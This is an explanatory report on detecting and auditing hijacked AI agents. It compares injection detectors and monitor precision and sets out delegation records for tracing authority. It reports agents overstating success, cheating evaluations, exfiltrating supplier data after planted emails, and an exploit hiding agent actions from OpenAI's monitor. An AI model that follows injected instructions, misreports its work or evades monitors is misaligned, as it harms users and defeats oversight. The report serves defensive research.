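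An agent that refuses an injection has no point of compromise, so calling the run compromised would send someone to undo actions the agent never took. The planted email is still evidence of an attempted attack, and calling the run normal would hide that evidence.

The finance assistant's run has two benign steps, an injection point at call 3, two more benign steps, hijacked steps at calls 6 and 7, and a benign hand-over at call 8. This doesn't quite fit any of AgentDrift's patterns, because delayed executions in the dataset have only one hijacked step. So even a fairly simple attack can fall outside the patterns in the training data.

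Pinjari and Saint-Germain generated all the runs with one model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and set the order of the labels in advance. The runs cover email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical work. They include 5,536 successful attacks, 1,500 refused attacks and 1,500 harmless runs with content that looks like an attack, such as a genuine security warning. The language model that screened the data misclassified some of these harmless runs as attacks. After a manual audit of 1,200 runs, Pinjari and Saint-Germain estimated that 99.6% of the labels were correct.

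Pinjari and Saint-Germain's *DriftNet* (2026) uses the dataset to train a detector. An existing text encoder turns each step's tool name, stated reasoning, arguments and result into a list of numbers. DriftNet adds four numbers that describe the email addresses and web links in the arguments, including whether they lie outside the user's known contacts and organisation. A small neural network then processes the whole run, predicts whether the agent was compromised and labels every step.

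The network can use later steps to interpret earlier ones. This is necessary because when the assistant first opens the planted email, an injection it will follow looks the same as one it will refuse, and only what the assistant does next distinguishes them.

The test used 1,722 runs whose task templates did not appear in training. The table compares DriftNet with a simple baseline that counts features such as outside recipients and suspicious keywords.

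| Kind of run | Number of runs | Flagged by the baseline | Flagged by DriftNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full hijack | 450 | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| Partial hijack | 208 | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| Delayed execution | 117 | 17.1% | 93.2% |
| Refused attack | 218 | 17.0% | 0% |
| Harmless but similar to an attack | 204 | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| Ordinary harmless run | 525 | 9.0% | 1.5% |

DriftNet also found the exact injection point in 98.7% of the attacked runs. It missed 12 attacks, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain read all of them. In nine, the result labelled as the injection point contained no readable instruction, so problems in the data may partly explain the misses. DriftNet gave 11 of the 12 missed attacks a probability below 12%, so a slightly lower alarm threshold would not have caught those 11.

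These scores may also be too optimistic because some of the invented worlds in which the runs take place contain mostly attacks and others mostly harmless runs. Each world has its own names, companies and addresses. A lookup based only on a run's world correctly classifies 86.9% of runs as attacked or not, compared with 55.0% for always choosing the more common answer. DriftNet's input includes the names, so it may have learned some of this pattern. That would not help it find the injection point within a run, so the location results are more convincing.

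The runs are also short, at 3 to 11 steps, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain have not tested DriftNet on logs of real agents. Even with perfect labels, DriftNet would not test what the agent would have done without the text. It only detects sequences that resemble the hijacked runs in its training data.

### Access and running cost

The methods require different kinds of access, so an investigator with only a log can use fewer of them than a company that controls the running agent.

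| Method | Access needed | Running cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MELON | The running agent's tool results and the ability to query its model | About twice the model calls, though the masked run can happen in parallel |
| AttriGuard | The running agent's history and the ability to query its model | About twice the tokens |
| ActGuard | Control of the agent's prompt and history, a verifier, and token probabilities from an open model | About 26% more in token costs and twice the time per task |
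| AgentWatcher | The agent's history and attention weights from an open model | 8.2 seconds per check on one A100 graphics processor |
| DriftNet | A log with reasoning, arguments and results, plus the user's contacts | One pass through a small network and a text encoder, with no calls to the agent's model |

MELON, AttriGuard and ActGuard can stop a call before it runs. AgentWatcher can halt the agent too, but its developers recommend checking only risky actions because of the delay. DriftNet reads recorded steps, so it can help an investigator decide what to undo but can't block an action by itself. DriftNet also needs content that OpenTelemetry leaves out by default.

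It isn't clear which model ActGuard's cost figures describe. Wang, Gu and colleagues label the comparison DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but the success rates listed next to the costs match those from their GPT-4o-mini test.

High scores against a fixed set of attacks may not hold against attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Causation and entitlement

Tool results are supposed to influence what an agent does. The finance assistant couldn't pay the right amount if it ignored everything it read. It probably wouldn't have looked up the purchase order (call 5) without the words "see purchase order 311" on the invoice, and it wouldn't have exported the supplier list (call 6) without the planted text. The counterfactual question therefore has the same answer for both calls.

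MELON might stop both calls. Its neutral prompt tells the model to carry out any instructions in the tool results, and the model could read "see purchase order 311" as an instruction. If the masked run looked up the purchase order, its call would match the assistant's, and MELON would treat a sensible check as an attack.

To tell the two calls apart, a monitor also has to judge whether the source was entitled to direct the action. The user asked the assistant to pay invoice 1042, so the invoice is a proper source for the amount and a reasonable guide to where the assistant can check it. The lookup only reads one of the company's own records. The user also asked for a summary of the supplier emails, so the emails can determine the summary's content, but their senders have no right to decide who receives the supplier list.

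AttriGuard gives an example of a similar limit. A user asks an agent to read a web page and email Alice if the page is in English, or Bob if it isn't. The page can properly determine which of them gets the email, but it should not cause the agent to email Carol.

Sometimes a user gives an outside source much more authority. MELON raised false alarms on nine of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, and all nine asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these are real security risks because the agent carries out instructions that nobody has checked. The risk is real, but an agent that follows the list is still doing what its user asked. The alarm is false if only the user can edit the list, but the same call might be part of an attack if a stranger can edit it, and the masked run would look the same in both cases.

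AttriGuard excludes cases in which the user lets the harmful action depend entirely on text that an attacker can change. The altered calendar event that got past SIEVE was such a case.

ActGuard's verifier does consider authority. Its instructions allow a bill to specify the account to be paid, but treat a demand to send money before answering the user as an injection. These rules would probably separate the purchase order from the planted email, but they would be less reliable if a thief wrote, "Please pay invoice 1042 to our new account." That looks like an ordinary payment detail, and the wording doesn't show whether the sender speaks for the supplier.

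Written rules can also give a source too much authority. The AgentWatcher paper suggests a rule that treats content as harmless if it comes from a source the user named. If the user asks the agent to read Alice's email, for example, instructions in that email would not count as an injection. With this rule, a monitor could treat the planted text in the finance assistant's case as harmless, because the user asked the assistant to read that week's supplier emails.

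A better rule would specify which actions each source can influence. An invoice could set the amount and point to a purchase order but couldn't change the supplier's bank account. No supplier email could trigger an export. The company would have to write these rules and keep them up to date. The monitor would also need reliable information about who sent each email, which the text of the run may not contain.

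DriftNet's contact list supplies some of this outside information, but it can show only whether the user knows the recipient. A known recipient may still have no right to what the assistant sends, as when a supplier is sent the other suppliers' bank details.

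## How often are the alarms right, and what does monitoring cost?

A monitor's precision falls as bad runs become rarer, and in ordinary use they may be far rarer than the 10 in 200 in the earlier example. In another invented example, a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day and attackers compromise 10 of them. A monitor with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would raise about 9.5 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones on an average day, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be right.

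The company could pass every alarm to a second check that keeps 90% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones.

| Stage | Compromised runs | Harmless runs | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All runs | 10 | 99,990 | |
| Flagged by the first check | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Still flagged after the second check | 8.6 | 20 | 30% |

The second check leaves fewer than 30 alarms a day to review, at the price of missing about one more compromised run.

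This calculation assumes that the two checks err independently, so the second is no more likely to flag a harmless run if the first has flagged it. That is often untrue. If the user asks the finance assistant to send the supplier list to the company's auditor, any check that reads only the tool calls may flag the run as theft. If the second check kept half of the false alarms instead of 2%, precision would be only 1.7%. A second check is more useful if it draws on different evidence, such as a record of approvals.

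Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check used in the company's coding agent. Before a risky action runs, a language model gives a yes-or-no answer on whether to block it, leaning towards blocking. If the answer is to block, the same model reviews the action again, this time with written reasoning. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, adding the second stage cut the share wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which the agent had tried something dangerous that its user hadn't authorised, adding it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

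Both stages read the same input apart from the final instruction, so they could easily share errors. But Anthropic measured them together, so its figures already include any overlap. The 0.4% applies to single calls, so if a harmless run has 100 such calls and the errors are independent, the check has about a one in three chance of blocking at least one.

### What reviewers found behind real alarms

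Snowflake, which sells a cloud data platform, reviewed 610 internal sessions that its own detector had flagged. The reviewers looked at the original requests, the agents' actions, evidence of authorisation and the outcomes.

| Reviewers' finding | Sessions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

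Even if all 28 unsettled cases proved real, precision would be only 8%. The detector mainly looks for people who use agents for cyber misuse, so these figures don't show how well it would catch an agent hijacked by prompt injection. Some of the confirmed cases, though, involved agents that went beyond what their users asked for.

The legitimate work, which included security reviews, troubleshooting, permission checks and telemetry analysis, looked dangerous because it used the same techniques as an attack. An engineer who tests what an account can reach may run the same commands as a thief who has stolen it. Snowflake found that neither the technique nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for knowing who had asked for the work and whether they had the authority to do so. Anthropic's classifier also had trouble judging authority, but it missed dangerous actions instead of flagging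 legitimate ones. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

Snowflake's review can't measure recall, because it covered only sessions that the detector had flagged. Calculating a false positive rate would also require the total number of harmless sessions that the detector examined. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged sessions helps little when bad ones are rare. In the invented company, about 99,000 runs a day go unflagged, and on average they include one compromised run every two days. Reading 1,000 of a day's unflagged runs would give about a 0.5% chance of finding a compromised one. Planting attacks is more practical, but it measures recall only for attacks like the planted ones.

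Snowflake also cites 98.2% accuracy for the fast decision models it plans to use, but doesn't describe the test. Accuracy is a weak measure when bad runs are rare. In the invented company, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate.

OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents produced far fewer alarms for its volume. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the system examined tens of millions of trajectories in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. That is at most one alert per 10,000 trajectories, or about seven a day. Many came from staff testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity level.

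OpenAI hasn't said how many of the alerts were right, so these counts don't give the monitor's precision. The monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately, and some they hadn't noticed. But employees can report only what they see, and OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in ordinary traffic.

OpenAI said in March that less than 0.1% of its traffic fell outside the monitor's coverage. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, later found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the system as it stood in July. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups have not verified the fixes.

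Commercial monitoring can produce many more alarms. Techzine's *New AI runtime risks demand large-scale AI runtime telemetry* reports that a product from Codenotary examines more than three million agent interactions a day and flags about 7% of them, or around 210,000. Codenotary counts compliance problems and excessive token use as well as security threats, which probably explains much of the difference from OpenAI. It doesn't report how many of the alarms were justified.

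A signal can also be too common to make a useful alarm. *Automated agent triage with Agent Tracing and Claude Routines*, by the software-monitoring company Sentry, reports that 83 of 400 sampled conversations with Sentry's own agent (about 21%) had at least one tool error. The agent usually corrected itself and tried again.

The share of bad runs varies between groups of users too. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports the results of using a language model to grade 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset and the rest from Zhang's AI research group, Transluce. Severe cases of an agent overstating its success made up 1.8% of the public sessions but only 0.1% of Transluce's. At those rates, a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of about 64% on the public sessions and 9% on Transluce's. A company therefore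 can't assume that a detector will be as precise on its own agents as it was on another company's.

### Where the 66.7% false positive rate comes from

In his review of earlier detectors, Zavrak describes a classifier that used OpenTelemetry traces and had a false positive rate of 66.7% on benign data. That rate comes from 15 benign traces, far fewer than the 35,000 synthetic traces Zavrak says the classifier was trained on.

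In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2026) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on 80,851 examples, 35,026 of them synthetic traces. Del Rosario then had the model classify 30 traces as benign, suspicious or malicious.

| Model's answer | 15 malicious traces | 15 benign traces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious | 9 | 10 |
| Suspicious | 6 | 5 |
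| Benign | 0 | 0 |

The 66.7% false positive rate means that the model called 10 of the 15 benign traces malicious. With so few benign traces, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 85%. The model never answered "benign", so if "suspicious" also counted as an alarm, its recall and false positive rate would both be 100%. Either way, it showed no ability to tell attacks from ordinary work.

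Del Rosario blames the training data, which he estimates was 90% attack-focused. It contained few examples of harmless workflows, so the model learned to classify almost any series of steps as a threat. When an agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report, the model classified this as data theft. His estimate looks too high, since nearly a quarter of the examples concerned helpfulness or factual accuracy, but a shortage of harmless workflows would still explain the errors.

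Del Rosario also tried a prompt that told the model most company workflows are harmless, listed signs of harmless workflows and of attacks, and gave two worked examples, but the scores on the same 30 traces didn't change. The model had answered 74.3% of questions correctly in a multiple-choice security test, so knowing about attacks wasn't enough to recognise them in a trace. The result shows the risk of unbalanced training data, but it isn't evidence that 66.7% is a typical rate for detectors that use OpenTelemetry.

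Missing evidence can produce similar error rates. *BenchShield* (2026) tested whether a language model could spot agents that had cheated to score well in an evaluation. The model received the task, the agent's trajectory and the final outcome, but no record of events on the host computer or of how the score was produced. Across 40 trajectories, it wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest agents and missed 65% of the cheats.

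### Storage, model calls and reviewers' time

Monitoring costs money before anyone reviews an alarm. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) reports on a Splunk survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals. In 57% of their organisations, collecting and analysing telemetry cost more than running the infrastructure it described, and half had received an unexpected telemetry bill that year. Splunk sells monitoring tools, and these costs cover other software as well as agents.

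A company can reduce storage by keeping only a sample of its records. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of network monitoring, where operators may log one packet in 1,000. Sampling works well for measuring traffic but badly for finding rare attacks. If the invented company kept one run in 1,000, it would record a compromised run about once every 100 days.

Srikumar and Nguyen's other suggestion, to monitor agents according to the harm they could do, suits this problem better. The company could store the full content of the finance assistant's calls but only the default fields for an agent that summarises meetings.

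Extra model calls are a second cost, which a layered design like Google's can reduce. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's classifiers for policy violations in a model's output once added 23% to computing costs, and that a light first check on all traffic cut the increase to about 1%.

Paying reviewers can be the largest cost. In Scale AI's *Detecting and Evaluating Agent Sabotage*, people spent an average of 103 minutes reading each raw transcript and still judged them poorly, with an AUROC of 0.65. At that pace, the invented company would need about 217 people working eight-hour days to review its 1,009 daily alarms, or about six with the second check. Those transcripts came from long and complicated simulations, so ordinary alarms may take much less time. At five minutes each, the 1,009 alarms would still take 84 hours a day to review.

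Users who are asked to approve each risky action stop paying attention, so their approval is a poor substitute for automated monitoring. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command that would not have run even if approved. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the company's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of requests.

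The experiment comes from a company promoting its own classifier, and the testers might have been more careful if they had been working on their own code. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that constant requests for confirmation don't lead to safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

If people respond to a monitor's alarms in the same way, each false alarm wastes their time and makes them less likely to stop a real attack later.

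### Rules that choose which actions a model audits

A company can save on model calls by using rules to decide which actions need an audit. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, propose a design that works as follows:

1. The system records the agent's reasoning, actions and exchanges with the outside world in a log that the agent can't alter.
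2. Before each action runs, ordinary code compares it with a set of rules. Some rules examine the action alone, while others look for a sequence, such as sensitive data entering the agent's context before an outgoing transfer.
3. If a rule matches, a language model reads the task, the recent records and a description of the rule. It then judges the action benign, suspicious or malicious.
4. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones flag the agent. The system blocks the action and terminates the agent.

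The rules stay fixed while the agent runs, but a language model writes them beforehand. It starts with a single rule that selects every action that can change something or send information out. It then studies the mistakes on a set of training runs and proposes new rules and new instructions for the auditor. The system accepts a revision only if it raises this score:

*J* = recall − false positive rate − 0.1 × (audit tokens per run ÷ tokens per run at the start)

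After five rounds on 80 training runs, recall was 95.0%, the false positive rate was 7.5% and the audit used 15,700 tokens per run, down from 34,300. This gave a score of 0.95 − 0.075 − 0.1 × 0.458, or 0.829, compared with 0.325 at the start. Because token use has a weight of only 0.1, saving half of the original tokens raises the score by 0.05, the same as a gain of five percentage points in recall.

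Zhang and colleagues then replayed 149 recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of simulated office work. They chose only runs that two separate judgements had labelled the same way, 81 as unsafe and 68 as safe. None of the tasks had appeared in training.

| Method | Recall | False positive rate | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
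| Starting rule | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Tuned rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned rules used 69% fewer tokens, but recall fell by about nine percentage points. The lower false positive rate is less certain, because it reflects false alarms on four safe runs instead of eight. On a separate validation set, tuning doubled the false positive rate from 12.1% to 24.2%.

The model caught ten unsafe runs only when it audited every action. In five of them, the rules had skipped the action that mattered. Two of these actions were browser clicks, which the log recorded by element number, so the rules had no information about what the agent had clicked. In the other five, the model reviewed the relevant actions but rated them too leniently.

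Some of the detections are doubtful too. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 5.5, and its provider's safety filter sometimes refused to process a trace. Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a detection, and 14 of the 59 detections with the tuned rules were based only on a refusal. Without refusals, recall would be 55.6%, though this is a lower bound because the audit stopped at the refusal. In one case, removing the word "silently" from a request to take screenshots stopped the filter from refusing.

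More than half of the test runs were unsafe, a far higher share than in ordinary use. With the same error rates, the invented company would get about seven true alarms a day and 5,900 false ones, a precision of about 0.1%. Because the system terminates every agent it flags, it would end those 5,900 harmless runs.

The token savings may hold up better when most runs are harmless. In two simulated multi-agent systems, the tuned rules cut token use by 82% and 86%, mostly because they triggered few audits of harmless runs. The monitoring system caught all 20 attacks and raised no false alarms on 20 harmless runs. But Zhang and colleagues say future tests should include harmless runs with legitimate sensitive operations, which are the most likely to cause false alarms.

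### Judging before or after an action

The timing of a check determines what it can prevent and how much evidence it has.

| System | Time of the check | Response to an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's auto mode | Before each risky action | Blocks the action and lets the agent try another way |
| Zhang and colleagues' design | Before each action that a rule selects | Blocks the action and terminates the agent |
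| OpenAI's internal monitor | Within 30 minutes of the end of a session | Sends the case to human reviewers |
| Sentry's nightly review | The next morning | Files a ticket for engineers |

When a check runs before an action, the agent has to wait for it, so the check must be fast. Del Rosario suggests less than half a second for live monitoring and 5 to 30 seconds per trace for later analysis, but he hasn't tested these design targets. Anthropic saves time by letting the agent read any file and edit files in its own project without a model's approval. For other actions, the first stage of the model's check produces only a single token.

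An early check is also based on an unfinished run. When the finance assistant proposes to export the supplier list in call 6, nothing yet shows that it will send the file to a stranger. A later reviewer has the whole run as evidence and can use a slower model or ask the user what they wanted.

The effect of a false alarm also depends on when the check happens. A false alarm after the run takes up reviewers' time but doesn't disturb the agent's work, while one before an action interrupts it. Anthropic's system tells the agent why the classifier blocked the action so that the agent can look for a safer route, and a false alarm therefore usually leads to one extra attempt. This also gives a compromised agent another try, so the system escalates to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is available, it ends the run.

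Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Instructions injected through an email therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations can't cause it to approve a bad action. But the classifier also can't determine where the agent found a value. If an email swapped the supplier's bank account, the classifier's input would include the payment but not the source of the account number. A later review of the full transcript could compare that number with the one on the invoice.

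Anthropic combines the two approaches when one agent hands work to another. The classifier checks the task before the hand-over and can refuse it. When the second agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything that agent did and adds a warning to the results if something looks wrong. If the finance assistant worked this way, the warning would arrive after the payments agent had paid the invoice.

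## Why do ordinary traces not show on whose authority an agent acted?

To decide whether an alarm was justified, Snowflake's reviewers had to find out who had asked for the work and whether that person had the right to ask. An ordinary trace links each operation to the one that started it, so it shows what caused a call but not who authorised it.

*SARC* (2026), a proposal for governing agent systems, separates four questions about an action: who requested it, which agent planned it, which agent executed it, and under whose authority. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records one agent's call but not which agent assigned it the task. A complete trace would fill that gap but still might not show whose authority the call relied on.

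### One delegation, many traces

A delegation, the grant of authority under which an agent acts, can last much longer than a trace. Suppose the finance manager tells the assistant to pay one supplier's invoices as they arrive over the next month. Each invoice starts a new run with a new trace identifier. The assistant makes every payment on the same authority, but nothing connects the traces.

Retries can also spread one delegation over several traces. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent that replans, retries, delegates or resumes after a crash can act on a single approval several times. Single-use tokens didn't prevent this, because the agent received a fresh token each time, so the issuer had to keep a lasting count of how often each approval had led to an action. If the finance assistant crashed after paying invoice 1042 and paid it again on restarting,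 the two payments could be recorded in separate traces that each looked correct.

One trace can also contain several delegations. In call 8, the finance assistant hands the payment to the payments agent. The user who asked for the payment may have no right to move money, and the payments agent may instead rely on a standing grant from the finance director to pay any approved invoice below €5,000. The trace is a single tree with the payment underneath the hand-over, so an investigator who followed it up to the root would find the user but not the director who authorised the payment.

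Mishra and Sharad measure the difference with Comp(*d*), the number of separate groups of causally linked events that contain actions under delegation *d*. If Comp(*d*) is greater than 1, the delegation covers work that the traces don't connect.

### Two histories that leave the same records

In another invented example, the finance manager gives the assistant two jobs within a minute. One is to pay invoice 1042, and the other is to check the suppliers' bank details and correct any that are out of date. The assistant works on both at once. Its tools drop the trace identifier, so each call starts a new trace. The table shows two ways to assign the six calls to the two jobs.

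| Recorded event | First assignment | Second assignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Read invoice 1042 | Payment | Payment |
| 2. Open the supplier list | Bank details | Bank details |
| 3. Read a supplier's email | Bank details | Payment |
| 4. Look up purchase order 311 | Payment | Payment |
| 5. Change the supplier's bank account | Bank details | Payment |
| 6. Pay the supplier | Payment | Payment |

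Under the first assignment, the assistant changed the bank account as part of a job that allowed the change. Under the second, it made the change while paying an invoice, perhaps because a thief's email told it to, and nobody had authorised the change as part of the payment. Both cases produce the same six records, with the same user, agent, times and outcomes.

Intact traces would help only if the assistant did each job in a separate run. If it did both in one run, all six calls would have the same parent.

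Mishra and Sharad prove that the problem is general. Let *E* be the set of recorded events, R_causal the causal links between them, and attr their attributes, such as the user, tool and time. *D* is the set of delegations, and R_auth is the set of pairs (*d*, *e*) in which event *e* took place under delegation *d*. Ordinary telemetry keeps the events, links and attributes but leaves out R_auth:

F(*E*, R_causal, attr, *D*, R_auth) = (*E*, R_causal, attr)

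The proposition is that R_auth is not identifiable, meaning that nobody can work out a unique R_auth from these records. The proof has four steps:

1. Take at least two events and two delegations, *d*₁ and *d*₂, and hold the links and attributes fixed.
2. Choose two different subsets of the events, *S* and *S*′. Each must contain at least one event but not all of them.
3. In one history, assign *S* to *d*₁ and the remaining events to *d*₂. In another, assign *S*′ to *d*₁ and the remaining events to *d*₂.
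4. The histories have different versions of R_auth, because *S* and *S*′ differ. But F drops R_auth, so both produce the same records.

Six events can be divided between two delegations in 62 ways if each delegation has at least one event. More computing power doesn't help identify the correct division, because the records lack the necessary information.

The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumption. It applies only if the records don't include which delegation each event belongs to, or anything equivalent. It also assumes that an event's attributes can be the same whichever delegation it belongs to, whereas real attributes often provide clues. If two different people had requested the two jobs and each event named the requester, the records would show which job each event belonged to. A stored transcript might show this too.

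Despite this result, an investigator can still judge one history much more likely than another. Reading invoice 1042, for example, almost certainly belonged to the payment job. But the change of bank account, which matters most, could plausibly have belonged to either job.

### Cloud logs that record part of the authority

Some widely used logs already record more than the telemetry in the proof. Google Cloud's *Example logs for service accounts* covers users who create short-lived credentials to act as a service account, which is an account for software rather than a person. Later log entries generally name both the service account and the user.

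Google Cloud also has "service agents", which are automated accounts rather than AI agents. Google acknowledges that it "can be hard to tell" from their logs whom they were acting for, so some of them record who created a job and the job's identifier. This comes close to recording a delegation, because the identifier can distinguish two jobs created by the same person.

Other logs record the person but not the job. The audit log of AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, has an onBehalfOf field that identifies the user, with a credential identifier next to it. If the finance manager had requested both jobs during one session, those fields might be the same for all six events. Kube Agentic Networking's proposal to pass along a user.id and an agent.id doesn't identify the job either.

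A name in a log also doesn't prove that the actor had permission. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which identifies an actor, from authority, which defines what that actor may do. Google Cloud's audit records can include an "authority selector" supplied by the caller, but with no guarantee that the caller was allowed to use that authority. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* warns that AWS doesn't control the value in its "source identity" field. Each company has to control how its users or sign-in system supply that value.

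### What a delegation record needs

Putting a session identifier on every event isn't enough to show on whose authority an agent acted. One session can include several requests, and one delegation can spread over many sessions when an agent retries or starts other agents. The identifier also doesn't show that one agent received its authority from another.

Adding a delegation_id field helps only if the rest of the system ensures that it reliably identifies the grant of authority behind each action. If the agent fills in the field, a compromised agent can copy the identifier of a harmless task. If a program reuses an old identifier, a search for actions taken under one grant will also return actions taken under another.

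Mishra and Sharad derive four requirements for records that can answer questions about delegation:

- The system ties every action to a lasting identifier for the grant of authority and to the principal who made it. The identifier keeps its meaning across tools and traces.
- It records authority separately from causation, so that one delegation can cover several traces and one trace can contain several delegations.
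- When an agent passes authority on, the new delegation has a link to its parent. An investigator can then search for everything done under the original grant, including the work of other agents.
- Different tools use the same names for similar actions, so that one search works across all of them. For example, "download" and "readFile" both become "read", while "addMember" and "createLink" both become "share".

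If the records are to serve as evidence, the gateway itself must also issue or check the identifier and bind it to an authenticated principal. Signed tokens can help carry that binding from one program to another.

Mishra and Sharad's record format has seven required fields: the time, an event identifier, the delegation identifier, the user, the agent, the tool and the action. Trace identifiers are optional, so the record of authority survives when a trace breaks. The link to a parent delegation is also optional, which makes sense for a user's original request, which has no parent. But if a program omits the link when one agent delegates to another, a search from the original grant will miss the second agent's actions.

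When a call arrives without a delegation, the gateway records the delegation as unknown rather than guessing, so an investigator can at least see where the evidence stops.

With these records, the bank-account change would carry the identifier of either the payment job or the bank-details job. The investigator could then see which job the change was made for, provided that the gateway had received the right identifier. That is harder to ensure if one agent works on both jobs in the same run. The gateway receives only the call, so the harness has to supply the job's identifier, and it may not have the information to determine which job the call serves. Running each job separately would make the assignment much more reliable.

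### The experiment on synthetic workflows

Without delegation identifiers, an investigator has to infer from clues which events belong to the same task. In an example from Mishra and Sharad, one user's agent makes five calls in a short time, each with its own trace. It reads a document, searches a Slack channel, reads another document, posts a draft summary and writes a report. These calls could plausibly be one task if grouped by time, two if grouped by tool, or five if grouped by trace.

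To measure how badly such methods perform, they simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, with 3,000 runs of each of three workflows:

- In the parallel workflow, an agent reads from several tools at once and then combines the results.
- In the multi-agent workflow, an agent starts other agents and passes authority to them.
- In the retry workflow, an agent fails, backtracks and tries again.

Mishra and Sharad gave only 60–80% of the events a trace identifier, to imitate tools with patchy support for tracing. They compared their records with three baselines. The first groups events by trace, or by session or task if the trace is missing. The second groups events that happen close together, using whichever of three time windows (5 seconds, 30 seconds or 2 minutes) works best. The third combines trace and session grouping with the time window and the user, agent and tool.

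The two main measures are ambiguity and recall. Ambiguity is how many groupings of the events fit the records, so 1 means no ambiguity. Recall here is the share of a delegation's events that a method puts in the matching group, unlike the detector's recall in earlier sections. The table also gives recall at the 5th percentile to show how the methods do on their hardest cases.

| Workflow | Baseline | Median ambiguity | Median recall | Recall at the 5th percentile |
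| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parallel | Trace | 1 | 6% | 3% |
| Parallel | Time window | 169 | 100% | 79% |
| Parallel | Combined | 1,543 | 100% | 100% |
| Multi-agent | Trace | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Multi-agent | Time window | 10,856 | 100% | 100% |
| Multi-agent | Combined | 107,718 | 100% | 100% |
| Retry | Trace | 1 | 4% | 3% |
| Retry | Time window | 130 | 100% | 68% |
| Retry | Combined | 1,107 | 100% | 100% |

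Grouping events by trace worked poorly in the parallel and retry workflows, because a typical delegation was scattered over 35 unconnected groups of events in the parallel workflow and 55 in the retry workflow. It worked much better in the multi-agent workflow because a typical delegation there formed a single connected trace, which Mishra and Sharad call a coincidence of their setup.

The paper's text and its results table differ on two of these figures. The text attributes the ambiguity of 10,856 to grouping by trace, but the table lists it under the time window. The text also reports that the combined method's recall falls to 79% at the 5th percentile in the parallel workflow, but the table lists that figure under the time window and shows the combined method staying at 100%.

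The text and table agree on the low recall of grouping by trace, so swapping two column headings wouldn't fix both errors. The table's ambiguity figure is more believable, because grouping by trace should not produce thousands of possible answers if every delegation in the multi-agent workflow forms one connected trace. It's harder to tell which version of the 79% is right. The difference matters because, according to the table, the strongest baseline almost never misses any of a delegation's events.

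Even perfect recall would not make that baseline good, because recall doesn't fall when a method lumps delegations together. If an investigator put all six of the finance assistant's calls in one group, that group would include every event from both the payment job and the bank-details job. Recall would be 100% for both, but the investigator would still not know which job the bank-account change belonged to. A fairer comparison would also measure how many events in each group came from other delegations.

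The ambiguity scores are also hard to interpret. In the parallel workflow, grouping by trace gets the ideal score of 1 because it produces only one answer, but that answer recovers only 6% of a typical delegation's events. The scores also can't count every assignment that the proposition allows, because even 20 events can be divided between two delegations in more than a million ways. They presumably count only the groupings that each method considers.

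Mishra and Sharad's method has an ambiguity of 1 and a recall of 100%, but only for events that pass through the gateway. It is bound to get these scores because the gateway both attaches the delegation identifiers and records the correct answers for the test. They say they ran the experiment to measure how far the baselines fall short, not to check their own method.

The simulation sent each call through the gateway with 80% probability. If recall included the calls that the gateway missed, it would average at most about 80%. The experiment therefore shows that correct identifiers make the search easy, but it doesn't test whether a company's software would attach the right identifier to each call.

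### The cost of the extra fields

Mishra and Sharad measured the overhead of the new fields in a small system that made real tool calls and produced about 70,000 events. The fields increased the size of each event from 341 to 588 bytes. Processing at the gateway added less than 0.3 milliseconds to at least 95% of calls.

The simulation's settings range from 200,000 delegations a day with 20 events each to 2 million with 500 events each. At 247 extra bytes per event, that would add between about 1 and 247 gigabytes of storage a day. This is a 72% increase over the bare records, but the percentage would be much smaller if the company also keeps the content of emails and documents.

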